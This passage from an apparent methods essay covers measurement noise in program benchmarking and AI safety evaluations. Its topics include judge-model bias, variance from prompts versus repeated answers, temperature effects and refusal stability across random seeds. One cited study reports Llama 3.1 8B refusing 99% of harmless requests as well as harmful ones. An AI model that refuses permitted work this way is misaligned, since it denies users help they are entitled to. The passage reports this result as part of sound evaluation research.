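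Mytkowicz and colleagues did this for perlbench. They combined 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes, ran each of the 484 combinations three times and found a ratio of 1.007 ± 0.003, a gain of less than 1%. The interval is probably too narrow, because the 484 combinations contain only 22 different link orders. If the ratio varies between link orders as much as it did in the earlier experiment, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.04, the interval's half-width should be nearly 0.02, which is wide enough that O3 might not help perlbench at all.

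### Shuffling memory during the run

Trying many set-ups takes time and covers only the details that researchers think to vary. Curtsinger and Berger (2013), in *STABILIZER*, point out that a single executable file is only one sample from all possible memory layouts, however often a researcher runs it. Their software, Stabilizer, changes a program's layout while the program runs. Every half second, by default, it starts moving the program's functions to new random addresses and changes the spacing on the stack. It also places new data objects at random. One execution therefore averages over many layouts. Stabilizer slowed programs by a median of 6.7%.

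Curtsinger and Berger used Stabilizer to compare O3 with O2 in another compiler, LLVM, on 18 SPEC programs. The running time changed significantly for nine programs, three of which became slower. Across all 18, the gain was indistinguishable from noise (p = 0.264). The significance test treats the programs as the units, so its noise includes the differences between programs. The result doesn't establish whether O3 would help a typical new program, but O3 clearly changed the running time of some of the programs tested.

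Kalibera and Jones object that constant reshuffling may produce far more variation than real systems have. The original software has long lacked a maintainer, and a newer version by Rosbach, also named *Stabilizer*, seems to crash sometimes when it randomises code or the stack.

### Link order with full-size inputs

Mytkowicz and colleagues needed 12 days to measure their slowest program, even with SPEC's small "training" inputs. Kalibera and Jones repeated the link-order experiment with training inputs and confirmed that link order mattered. The running times of xalancbmk, which processes XML documents, varied by 4% with random link orders and by 1% without them.

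They then tested the full-size inputs that researchers are supposed to use. On one machine, they ran each of the 12 integer programs 30 times with the default code layout and 30 times with a new random layout for each run. Random layouts increased the variation in every program, but it never exceeded 1.7% and stayed below 1% in ten of the 12. Layout therefore adds much less noise to a realistic measurement than the earlier experiments suggested.

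Two programs, however, were consistently slower with random layouts than with the default one, xalancbmk by 3.3% and mcf by 6.8%. Randomising had changed the quantity measured, from the speed of one layout to the average speed over many. Kalibera and Jones think researchers usually want the average, but they leave the choice to the experimenter.

How much these effects matter also depends on the size of the difference being measured. A recent benchmarking guide from Inria, a French research institute, recommends both the 2009 paper and the one on Stabilizer. Its author still runs benchmarks on a personal computer, sometimes while checking email, and finds that this mostly works. A layout effect of 2% cannot explain why one program takes half as long as another, but it could explain a speed-up of 1%.

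### A judge that is wrong by three points

Safety evaluations have uncontrolled variables too. An evaluator typically phrases each request in one way, picks one judge model and writes one set of instructions for it. These choices stay the same no matter how many runs follow.

Suppose a judge scores the erratic model from the first section, which complies with each of 500 harmful requests 8% of the time. The judge labels every harmful answer correctly but also counts some refusals as compliance, perhaps because they include general background on the topic. If it mislabels an average of 15 of the 500 answers per run, the reported rate averages 11% instead of 8%.

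After one run, the 95% half-width is about 2.7 points, and the interval has a 42% chance of containing the true 8%. After 20 runs, or 10,000 answers, the half-width is 0.6 points. The interval now runs from about 10.4% to 11.6% and has practically no chance of containing 8%, because the judge's three-point error is five times the half-width.

The evaluator would learn more by checking the judge. If people correctly label a random sample of answers, the average difference between the judge's labels and theirs estimates the judge's error. About 1,100 labelled answers would determine this error to within ±1 point. Subtracting it from the result of the 20 runs would give a rate close to 8%, with a half-width of about 1.2 points. The interval would be twice as wide as before, but the judge's error would no longer shift it away from the true rate.

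Errors of this size are realistic. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had several judges score the same answers from 0 to 1. On one measure, the average score was 0.898 from one judge and 0.823 from another, and the gap persisted across samples. Scores for the same answer varied two to four times as much among three judges as across ten runs of a single judge.

### How much of the variance comes from the judge

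Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured this for a safety benchmark, AILuminate. Four models answered 36 demonstration prompts from the benchmark, which left 141 answers after Messing dropped three. Three judge models then decided whether each answer was safe. Messing varied the wording of the judges' instructions and repeated the calls, then used a statistical model to estimate how much each source contributed to the uncertainty of the average safety score:

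| Source of variation | Share of the variance of the average |
|---|---|
| Some judges are stricter overall | 43.8% |
| Answers within a hazard category differ | 20.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular answers | 16.7% |
| Judges react differently to a change in wording | 12.4% |
| Wording has the same effect on all judges | under 0.5% |
| The same judge varies when repeated | under 0.5% |

The other sources each contributed less than 5%. Nearly all the answers were clearly safe, and the judges disagreed mostly about the 6% that were borderline.

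These are shares of the variance of an average, so they depend on how many times the experiment repeats each thing. With N answers, M judges, V wordings and R repeated calls, and leaving out some smaller terms, the formula is

variance of the average ≈ σ²(answers)/N + σ²(judges)/M + σ²(wordings)/V + σ²(answers × judges)/(NM) + σ²(wordings × judges)/(VM) + σ²(repeats)/(NVMR)

where a term such as "answers × judges" stands for disagreement about particular answers. With 141 answers, three judges, five wordings and eight repeats, the divisor for repeats is nearly 17,000, while the divisor for judges is 3. A judge can therefore be quite inconsistent on single answers without adding much uncertainty to the average.

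By the same formula, using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many measurements. Five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would require 120 times as many measurements as the simplest design and reduce the error by only another 5%.

The study used only three judges, a small basis for estimating how much judges differ in general, although the judge-related share stayed between 68% and 83% whichever one Messing left out. Each model answered each request only once, so the figures for repetition concern the judge and do not show how much the models' answers vary. MLCommons, the organisation behind AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for the work.

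In a separate test, Messing showed that more data can make a confidence interval less reliable. Three judges, each given five sets of instructions, compared pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The intervals were meant to contain the average over all 15 combinations. Those computed from a single combination had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the average only 78% of the time.

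Other studies also find large differences between judges, though their size depends on the task. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), fixed differences in strictness made up over 94% of the variance of the score on a conversation benchmark, under the paper's default design. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) attributes 43.8% of the variance in scores to the judge for summaries, but only 0.6% for translations. Running the judge repeatedly can also help, since Yagubyan found that 44.7% of the variance in judges' scores for single answers was random variation between calls about the same question.

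The judge's instructions also affect its verdicts. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), replacing a detailed scoring form with a one-sentence instruction lowered one judge's agreement with the correct labels by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points, far more than its variation between reruns. The size of the effect differed with another judge and another tested model, and on hard tasks its direction could also change. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges with two versions of each instruction that asked for the same thing. To separate the effect of wording from chance, it compared each judge's agreement across the two versions with its agreement across repeated runs of an identical prompt. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the reduction exceeded the study's threshold for a practically meaningful effect.

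### Rewording the question

In the AILuminate study, only the judges saw different wordings. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed the questions given to the tested models. They added typos, spaces and quotation marks, or paraphrased the text, and checked that the correct answer stayed the same. For most of the open-weight models, about half of the variance in correctness came from differences between versions of the same question, and the rest from differences between questions. For two commercial models, differences between versions accounted for over 25% of the variance.

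These shares are upper limits on the effect of wording, because the researchers ran each version only once and could not separate that effect from answer variance. They also include flips that cancel out over many questions and so do not bias the average score. Some changes did shift the average, however. The most harmful typo or spacing change lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by an average of 6.5 percentage points, and the most harmful paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. The tests measured knowledge, reasoning and programming, so the figures may not apply to refusals.

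The share of variance that comes from repeated runs also depends on what researchers measure. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, found that differences among a model's repeated answers to the same prompt accounted for 10.6% of the variance in originality but 33.7% of the variance in the number of ideas.

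A change in the required answer format can outweigh all of this. Messing tested five prompts on a multiple-choice exam, one of which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many answers to that prompt were cut off because they ran too long. Across the other four prompts, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, and wording explained 2.7% of the variance of the average. Including the prompt without the instruction and counting its unfinished answers as wrong would have raised that share to 70%. Messing excluded that prompt because it no longer tested the same thing as the others, and an average that included it would have mixed the model's knowledge with a fault in the experiment.

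### When to randomise a setting

Randomising a setting is right when its value is arbitrary and the conclusion should hold for other values. The wording of harmful requests is the clearest case, since users phrase the same request in many ways. The test wordings should resemble what users write. Adding quotation marks to every request may reveal a weakness, but the result is weak evidence of the average harm rate in ordinary use.

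The evaluator must also decide how often to draw a new value. Wang counts prompt formatting among the sources of answer variance and suggests measuring it with a new random draw for each question. Independent errors then partly cancel within a single run. If a whole run shares one wording, its error affects all 500 answers alike, and the number of wordings limits the precision. If the harm rate has a standard deviation of 2 points between wordings, an evaluator who tries five wordings gets a half-width of about 2.5 points (2.78 × 2/√5), even with unlimited answers to each.

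An evaluator measuring the harm rate of a particular product should use that product's settings, including its temperature, system prompt and any filters. An average of Claude Fable 5.1's scores with and without the consumer website's system prompt would describe neither version. Similarly, a company that distributes one executable file should time that file, even if its layout happens to make it run faster.

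A fixed setting is less likely to bias a comparison between models, but it still can. The difference between two models' harm rates stays correct if the judge adds three points to both, but not if the judge is stricter with one model's style of refusal. Link order biased comparisons between the O2 and O3 versions of a program in the same way, by affecting the two versions differently. Romanou and colleagues found that a single type of change to the questions altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

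A developer who can choose the settings freely can also pick a flattering result. If scores from different set-ups are normally distributed, the best of 27 will on average be about two standard deviations better than the mean. Messing chose 27 because Meta had reportedly tested that many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena before a launch. A developer who tried several judges and published the lowest harm rate would benefit in the same way. Fixing the judge and the instructions before seeing any results prevents this, but does not remove the judge's bias.

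Using several judges reduces the influence of any one judge, but it cannot correct a mistake they all share. If every judge counts a refusal with background information as compliance, the average compliance rate across judges will be too high. Messing therefore treats the correctness of judges as a separate question, which requires labels from outside the experiment. The exception is a judge that is part of the product, such as a filter that blocks answers it classifies as harmful. To find out how many answers the filter will block, the evaluator should use that filter, even if it makes mistakes.

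## Benchmark questions: more prompts or more answers per prompt

Once an evaluator has settled the wording, the judge and the model's settings, the remaining choice is how many prompts to send and how many times to send each. An evaluator limited to 2,500 answers could send 2,500 prompts once each or 500 prompts five times each. The judge grades the same number of answers either way, but the two designs do not measure the harm rate equally well.

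### What each kind of repetition reduces

Every prompt has an average score x, which for a harmful request is the probability that the model complies. A single answer scores 0 or 1, so it misses x by a random amount ε:

score = x + ε

The prompt variance is the variance of x across prompts. The answer variance is the average over all prompts of x(1 − x), the variance of ε for a given prompt.

Suppose the model gives K independent answers to each of n prompts. Averaging the K answers to one prompt divides the variance of ε by K, but it does nothing to x, which is the same for all K answers. Averaging over n independent prompts then divides everything by n. The result, which Miller derives, is

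variance of the average score = (prompt variance + answer variance/K)/n

and the standard error is its square root. More prompts reduce both kinds of variance, while more answers per prompt reduce only the answer variance. Program timing follows the same equation, with executions in place of prompts and iterations in place of answers.

Miller gives the example of a test where x is equally likely to take any value between 0 (impossible questions) and 1 (questions the model always gets right). The prompt variance is then 1/12 and the answer variance 1/6. Compared with one answer per question, K answers multiply the variance of the average by (1 + 2/K)/3. Two answers remove a third of the variance, four remove half, and no number of answers can remove more than two thirds. The confidence interval shrinks more slowly because its width is proportional to the square root of the variance. Two answers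 narrow it by 18%, four by 29%, and an unlimited number by 42%.

### A model that usually refuses

Harmful requests rarely spread out so evenly. Suppose a model always refuses 90% of the prompts and complies half the time with the other 10%. Its harm rate is 5%, and

prompt variance = 0.1 × 0.5² − 0.05² = 0.0225

answer variance = 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025

The table gives the standard error of the harm rate for several designs, in percentage points. The last column gives the standard error an evaluator would get by pooling all the answers and treating them as independent.

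| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Total answers | Standard error | Standard error from pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| 500 | 50 | 25,000 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

With 2,500 answers, adding new prompts reduces the standard error by more than half, while repeating the same 500 prompts reduces it by about a quarter. Even unlimited answers to those 500 prompts would leave it at 0.67.

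Pooling is wrong because it also divides the prompt variance by K. With five answers to each of 500 prompts, it gives a standard error of 0.44, which would be correct for 2,500 different prompts. The error grows with repetition, and at 50 answers per prompt the pooled standard error is almost five times too small. The correct standard error comes from the 500 prompt averages.

### Prompts that come in groups

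Repeated answers to one prompt are an example of a *cluster*, a group of scores that tend to be high or low together. Different prompts can form clusters too, as when a reading test asks several questions about the same passage. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which social scientists developed for such data:

(clustered standard error)² = (naive standard error)² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

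Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two different questions from the same cluster, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all such pairs, counting each pair in both orders. If scores in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If scores within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out and the standard error stays close to the naive figure. If all scores within each cluster are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation.

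Miller computed naive and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. Since the number of questions needed grows with the square of that ratio, the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. On RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage instead of 16, the ratio was 1.10.

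When every cluster has m scores, and scores in the same cluster have correlation ρ, the naive standard error is too small by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). In the earlier example of 50 ideas phrased ten ways each, a correlation of 0.5 would make the standard error 2.3 times too small. If the model also answers each request several times, the idea is still the highest level of clustering, so the evaluator should compute the interval from one average per idea.

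*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes free software that handles both kinds of cluster by resampling whole clusters instead of single scores. The paper attributes Miller's factor of three to repeated answers, but that factor came from questions that shared a passage.

### What a new prompt costs

If new prompts cost nothing, the evaluator should never ask for a second answer. For a fixed total of N answers, the variance of the average score is

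(K × prompt variance + answer variance)/N

which is smallest at K = 1. *CyclicJudge* reaches the same conclusion for conversation tests and recommends repeating answers only after the evaluator has used every scenario in the data set.

Messing tested this advice on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by comparing ways to use the same number of model calls. One design asked each question three times in the same words. Another asked new questions until the pool of 200 ran out, then reworded the old ones. The design with repeats had 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error, depending on the number of calls. Adding new wordings also gave less error than stopping at one call per question, roughly half as much when there were many calls. A new wording can be a better use of a call than an exact repeat because it gives a fresh answer and also averages out the effect of the wording.

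New prompts do cost something, however. Somebody has to write each harmful request and check that a good model should refuse it and that it doesn't duplicate another. The formula that Kalibera and Jones use to choose the number of iterations per execution then gives the best number of answers per prompt:

K = √[(cost of a new prompt/cost of one more answer) × (answer variance/prompt variance)], rounded up

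Suppose a new prompt costs 100 times as much as one more answer. For the model that refuses 90% of prompts, the best number of answers per prompt is K = √(100 × 0.025/0.0225) ≈ 10.5, which rounds to 11. The budget for 500 prompts with one answer each would also cover about 455 prompts with 11 answers each, and the standard error would fall from 0.97 to 0.74 percentage points. Reaching 0.74 with single answers would cost about 75% more. As with program timing, the exact number matters little. For the same money, five answers per prompt would give a standard error of 0.76, and 30 would give 0.78.

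Repetition helped less in the programming test of Zhou and colleagues, where models passed or failed most problems consistently. For the median model, the answer variance was about a third of the prompt variance. Even unlimited attempts would have narrowed its confidence interval by only 14%, and by 23% for the model that would have gained most. Their five attempts per problem would be the best choice if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as an attempt. They calculate that repetition becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than 3.5 times as much as an attempt, because the formula then gives a best number of attempts above 1. But attempts come in whole numbers, so a second attempt breaks even only when a new problem costs about seven times as much as an attempt.

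To use the formula, an evaluator must estimate both variances, which requires at least two answers per prompt. If a share p of the K answers to a prompt comply, that prompt's answer variance is p(1 − p) × K/(K − 1), and the evaluator averages this over all prompts. The prompt variance is the variance of the prompts' average scores minus this averaged answer variance divided by K, the same correction Kalibera and Jones apply to execution means.

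Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three answers per prompt. They used such pilots on half their problems to predict the ratio of answer variance to prompt variance on the other half. The typical error was 0.18 to 0.27, which is large for a ratio with a median of 0.34. But a rough estimate is usually enough to choose K, because the cost changes slowly near the optimum.

The evaluator should also keep the score of every answer, not just the total for each run. Wang simulated five runs of a 100-question test and estimated the answer variance first from the individual scores and then from the run totals. The estimates from the totals had about 500 times the variance of those from the individual scores.

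### Why a lower temperature does not help

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove answer variance unless the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at the lower temperature. Lowering it seems easier than other methods because a model at temperature zero gives nearly the same answer every time.

Setting the temperature to zero may only move variance from the answers to the prompts. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and at temperature 1 its probability of choosing the right token is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. As in the earlier example, the prompt variance is 1/12 and the answer variance is 1/6. At temperature zero the model always picks the likelier token, so probabilities above one half become 1 and those below become 0. The answer variance disappears, but the prompt variance triples to 1/4. The total variance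 with one answer per question is therefore still 1/4, and collecting more answers per question can no longer reduce it.

Wang saw much the same thing in real comparisons between models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer programs. The total variance was similar at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2, but most of it came from the answers at 0.8 and from the questions at 0.2.

Setting the temperature to zero can also change the average score. In another of Miller's examples, the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, and the expected score rises from 67% to 75% at temperature zero. The effect could be more serious for a harm rate. Suppose a model complies 45% of the time with a tenth of the prompts and always refuses the rest, and its first token determines whether it complies. Its harm rate is 4.5% at temperature 1 and zero at temperature zero, but people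 using it at temperature 1 would still get harmful answers.

When the whole answer is one token, Miller recommends reading the model's probability for the correct token directly, which gives x without any answer variance. This method does not work for most harmful requests, because the judge has to read a full answer.

### A sample or the whole target

The standard errors so far assume that the prompts are a random sample from a larger population. Wang considers this right for most evaluations, because people care more about the ability a test measures than about its particular questions. The exceptions are tests whose specific questions are the goal, such as a driving test with a published list of questions or a set of important unsolved problems. NIST lets the evaluator choose whether to treat the prompts as a sample or as a fixed set, but wants the choice stated. Zhou and colleagues report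 an interval for each.

Whether a score is meant to describe new problems or only those tested can matter more than any number of repetitions. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4.1 passed 59.6% of its attempts. The 95% half-width of that figure is about 9.1 points as an estimate for new problems, but about 2.1 points as an estimate for the 99 problems tested. Pooling all the attempts gives a half-width of 4.3 points. In simulations based on three of the models, these pooled intervals contained the average for the wider population of problems only 60% to 72% of the time.

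For the model that refuses 90% of prompts, five answers to each of 500 prompts give a confidence interval with a half-width of 1.5 points for the refusal rate on similar prompts in general, and 0.6 points for the rate on these 500 prompts alone.

Both intervals are special cases of one formula. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) considers an evaluator who draws n items at random from a benchmark of N and wants to know the average on the full benchmark. In the notation used here, the variance is

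[(1 − n/N) × prompt variance + answer variance/K]/n

If the benchmark has far more prompts than the evaluator runs, n/N is close to 0 and the formula reduces to Miller's. If the evaluator runs every prompt, n/N is 1 and the prompt variance drops out. An evaluator who runs 500 of a benchmark's 1,000 prompts to save money should count half of the prompt variance.

Even the wider interval may understate the uncertainty, since harmful requests are rarely a random sample. It is still the better choice for a claim about requests in general, because the narrower interval does not account for how results might differ on other requests.

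### Statistical models with several levels

Some researchers replace these formulas with statistical models that estimate all the sources of variation together. NIST applied *generalized linear mixed models* to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. These mixed models estimate an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question from the combined results. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, they gave narrower intervals for the wider population of questions than averaging repeated answers did. Mixed models require more assumptions about the data, but evaluators can check some of them.

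The mixed models also show where repetition would help. The language models that NIST tested had similar average scores, about 83%, on two reasoning tasks. Their answers to the same question were less consistent on the task that asks whether logical arguments are valid, while the questions varied more in difficulty on the task about small tables of data. Repeated answers would therefore help more on the logic task and new questions more on the table task, a difference that the average scores alone don't show.

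*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, takes a similar approach to evaluations with more levels. It models repeated answers within questions, questions within subject areas, and subject areas within broader domains. The method is Bayesian, meaning it starts from a stated assumption about plausible values, called a *prior*, and updates it with the results. It also uses *partial pooling*, so the estimate for a group with few results also draws on results from similar groups.

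Luettgau and colleagues welcome Miller's call for error bars but object that the formulas need a lot of data. The usual interval assumes that averages follow a bell-shaped curve, which is doubtful with fewer than 20 to 30 results per group. Samples this small are common when language models work as agents on long tasks, because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars. The objection hardly applies to 500 prompts with a harm rate of 5%, but harm rates close to zero need different intervals even with large samples.

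In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The plain average over all the answers is about 78%, because most of the questions tested reasoning. Luettgau and colleagues' Bayesian model estimates overall performance as halfway between the two domain scores, with a much wider interval. Averaging the two scores gives the same halfway point without a Bayesian model. The wider interval is more informative, but its width depends heavily on the prior, because two domains provide little information about how much domains vary in general.

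Partial pooling helps an evaluator learn more from the data, but it cannot show how a model would respond to kinds of requests that the benchmark doesn't include.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

The case for repetition is stronger when the evaluator wants to compare two models, or one model before and after an update. If both answer the same prompts, the evaluator can subtract one score from the other for each prompt and compute the standard error from the n differences. This is a *paired comparison*. For models A and B, the variance of the average difference is

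[Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B) + (answer variance of A + answer variance of B)/K]/n

The covariance, Cov(x_A, x_B), is large when the same prompts are difficult for both models. Pairing then removes much of the prompt variance, but it does not reduce the answer variance, because the two models sample their answers independently.

Miller gives an example with evenly spread difficulty, a correlation of 0.5 between the models and no answer variance. Pairing lowers the variance per question from 1/6 to 1/12. (The paper has 1/9, apparently an arithmetic slip.) To detect a true difference of δ 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the evaluator needs

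n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance per question/δ²

For a difference of 3 points, this comes to about 730 questions, compared with 969 in the paper. If each model also has an answer variance of 1/6 and the test has 198 questions, the smallest detectable difference is about 13 points with one answer per question and about 7 points with ten.

Wang measured prompt variance and answer variance for more than 100,000 pairs of language models on many tests. At ordinary temperatures (0.7 to 1), the answer variance in paired comparisons was usually larger than the prompt variance. In comparisons between models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the prompts typically contributed less than half as much to the standard error as the answers did.

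HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, shows how much an evaluator can gain. For models that solve about half the problems, Wang gives these figures:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, one answer | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2% | 2–4% |

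Averaging alone leaves the prompt variance in place, and pairing alone leaves the answer variance. Using both reduces the difference needed for significance from 11 points to between 2 and 4. The last column gives the smallest observed difference that counts as significant, but a true difference of that size would reach significance only about half the time. A true difference has to be about 1.4 times as large to be detected 80% of the time, or 3 to 6 points when averaging and pairing are combined.

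Paired comparisons require each model's score on every question, but developers often publish only totals. Chandrahas had only the totals for nine models on MMLU, and so had to treat the models as if they had answered different questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking, of 0.8 to 1.3 points, were not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Some of them might have been significant in a paired analysis.

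### Why the measurements seem to disagree

Wang finds that repetition can help a lot, while Zhou and colleagues find that it helps little. The findings differ partly because Zhou and colleagues' headline figures are for the scores of single models. Wang finds that success rates on individual questions often follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the model's average score. Under this distribution, a single model's prompt variance and answer variance are both p(1 − p)/2, so repetition can remove at most half of the total variance. If exactly the same questions are difficult for two models, the prompt variance cancels in the difference between their scores. Only the two answer variances remain, so repetition can remove nearly all of the uncertainty.

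Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to 0.3 for most models, which makes answers more consistent, and they warn that their results may not hold at higher settings. With only 99 problems, even paired comparisons could not distinguish 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in their ranking.

The same reasoning applies to a safety update. Suppose the model that refuses 90% of prompts is updated so that it complies with the other 10% only 40% of the time, down from 50%. The overall harm rate falls from 5% to 4%. With 500 prompts and one answer per prompt from each version, the standard error of the paired difference is 1.0 points, as large as the improvement. With five answers per prompt it is 0.46 points, and a one-point improvement would usually be significant or close to it. Ignoring the pairing would raise the standard error for the same five answers to 0.97 points.

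New prompts would still help slightly more than repeated answers, because they reduce both kinds of variance. With 2,500 prompts and one answer from each version, the standard error would be 0.45 instead of 0.46. But that gain would hardly justify writing 2,000 more prompts.

As in program timing, enough repetition also makes trivial differences statistically significant. In Wang's example, one model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and the other has a 61% chance.

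All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and the analysis does not adjust for clusters of related questions. Refusals may behave differently, especially when two developers disagree about what a model should refuse. Suppose two models each comply with 5% of the prompts every time and refuse the rest, and they never comply with the same prompt. With 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference between their harm rates over similar prompts is 1.4 percentage points, and rerunning the same prompts would not reduce it.

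## Refusals by four open models across random seeds

Before labeling a model as refusing a harmful request, an evaluator has to decide how many answers to base that label on. Larsen collected 20 answers per prompt to measure how often models switch between refusing and complying. The models were Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B from Alibaba, and Gemma 3 12B from Google. They have between 7 and 12 billion parameters, and anyone can download their weights.

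Each model received 876 harmful requests at four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0) with five random seeds at each, for a total of 70,080 answers across the four models. A *seed* is the number that starts a random number generator, so changing it changes the random choices of token. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and Larsen revised it in October 2026. According to the revision, the requests came from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, but the first version named a third, BeaverTails.

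### Labels, flips and the stability index

A judge model gave each answer one of three labels: *refuse*, *partial* (limited help with warnings) or *comply*. Larsen's stability index for a prompt is the share of its answers that carry the most common label:

stability index = answers with the most common label/all answers

If all 20 answers get the same label, the index is 1. Larsen calls a prompt unstable when the index is below 0.8, so that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agree. The flip rate is the share of prompts that receive at least two different labels. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, as the judge, the results were:

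| Model | Flip rate | Unstable prompts | Mean stability index | Answers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 6.7% | 0.965 | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 10.4% | 0.944 | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.7% | 11.8% | 0.938 | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 12.0% | 0.938 | 81.3% |

Gemma was the most stable model and refused least often, and Larsen suggests that there may be a tradeoff between strictness and stability. Four models are too few to establish this, and Llama refused almost as rarely as Gemma but flipped on 50% more prompts.

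The index measures consistency, so a high score doesn't mean that a model behaves well. A model would score 1 if it complied with every request or if it refused every one. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced ordinary letters with look-alike characters and told Llama 3.1 8B that the text was encoded. The model then refused 99% of harmful requests and 99% of harmless ones.

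Higher temperatures made the models less consistent. Averaged over the four models, the flip rate among five answers at the same temperature rose from 7.8% at temperature zero to 19.4% at 1.0. Some prompts flip even at temperature zero because the hardware and the judge can still introduce variation.

These rates look lower than those in the table, but they come from five answers per prompt instead of 20. If a prompt gets its less common label with probability x, the chance of seeing both labels among k independent answers is

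1 − x^k − (1 − x)^k

If a model refuses a prompt 5% of the time, the chance of seeing both a refusal and a compliant answer is 23% with five answers and 64% with 20. Collecting more answers therefore tends to make a model look less stable, and flip rates from studies with different numbers of answers are not comparable. The stability index falls as answers are added, though the effect is smaller. For a prompt with an even chance of refusal and compliance, the expected index is 0.69 with five answers and 0.59 with 20.

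### Requests for copyrighted text

Most of the least stable prompts requested copyrighted material, such as song lyrics or passages from books. One of them received 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers. Prompts with obviously dangerous words such as "bomb" or "kill" were slightly more stable than average, and prompts of several sentences were slightly less stable, but both correlations were weak (0.18 and −0.21).

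The flip rate therefore depends on the mix of requests. Without the copyright requests, these models would probably be more consistent, and the overall flip rate of a quarter may not hold for requests about weapons or violence.

### One answer, three or ten

To find out how many answers a label needs, Larsen used the 20 answers per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, this time with the larger Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. The procedure drew some of the 20 at random, took their most common label, and checked whether it matched the most common label of all 20. Larsen then repeated this at each fixed temperature, with the majority of the five answers as the reference:

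| Answers drawn | All temperatures pooled | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 97.8% | | | | |
| 20 | 100% | | | | |

The revised abstract makes the recommended number of answers per prompt depend on temperature, but the conclusion still recommends at least three. By Larsen's figures, three answers are more than necessary at temperature 0 and give just under 95% agreement at temperature 1.0.

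The 100% figures are uninformative because the sample and the reference are the same answers. Larsen acknowledges this but still concludes that agreement above 97% "requires the full five-seed set" at the two higher temperatures. Once three answers had fallen short, that was the only possible result, because each temperature had only five answers. With ten seeds, five might also have fallen short.

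The overlap also inflates the other figures. In the earlier example, where a model complies with a request 40% of the time, the majority of three fresh answers gives the usual label 65% of the time. If the three answers come from a set of five, their majority matches that of the set 83% of the time. The 92.5% in the first row of the table is the mean stability index under this judge, not a separate measurement, because an answer drawn at random matches the majority exactly as often as the majority label occurs.

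Pooling the temperatures causes a different problem, because twenty answers from four temperatures are not identically distributed. Their majority label may not be the most common label at any temperature that people use. In the December version, Llama complied in 5.9% of all its answers but only 3.0% at temperature 1.0, possibly because its text became less coherent. The fixed-temperature columns avoid this mixing but use only five answers per prompt.

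The 95% agreement is an average over all prompts, including many that the model refuses every time. Mismatches occur only on prompts with mixed labels. In the December version, 32% of prompts had mixed labels under the Llama judge, so three answers gave the wrong majority for about 15% of those prompts.

### How many answers a label needs

The number can be calculated directly from the probability x of the less common label. The share of n independent answers with that label has a standard error of √(x(1 − x)/n), and the majority is wrong when the share exceeds one half. For a 95% chance of the right majority, the gap between x and one half has to be at least 1.645 standard errors, which gives

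n ≈ 2.7 × x(1 − x)/(0.5 − x)²

The approximation is good when x is fairly close to one half. Exact calculation gives the smaller numbers in this table:

| Probability of the less common label | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 |
| 10% | 3 |
| 20% | 7 |
| 30% | about 15 |
| 40% | about 65 |
| 45% | about 270 |

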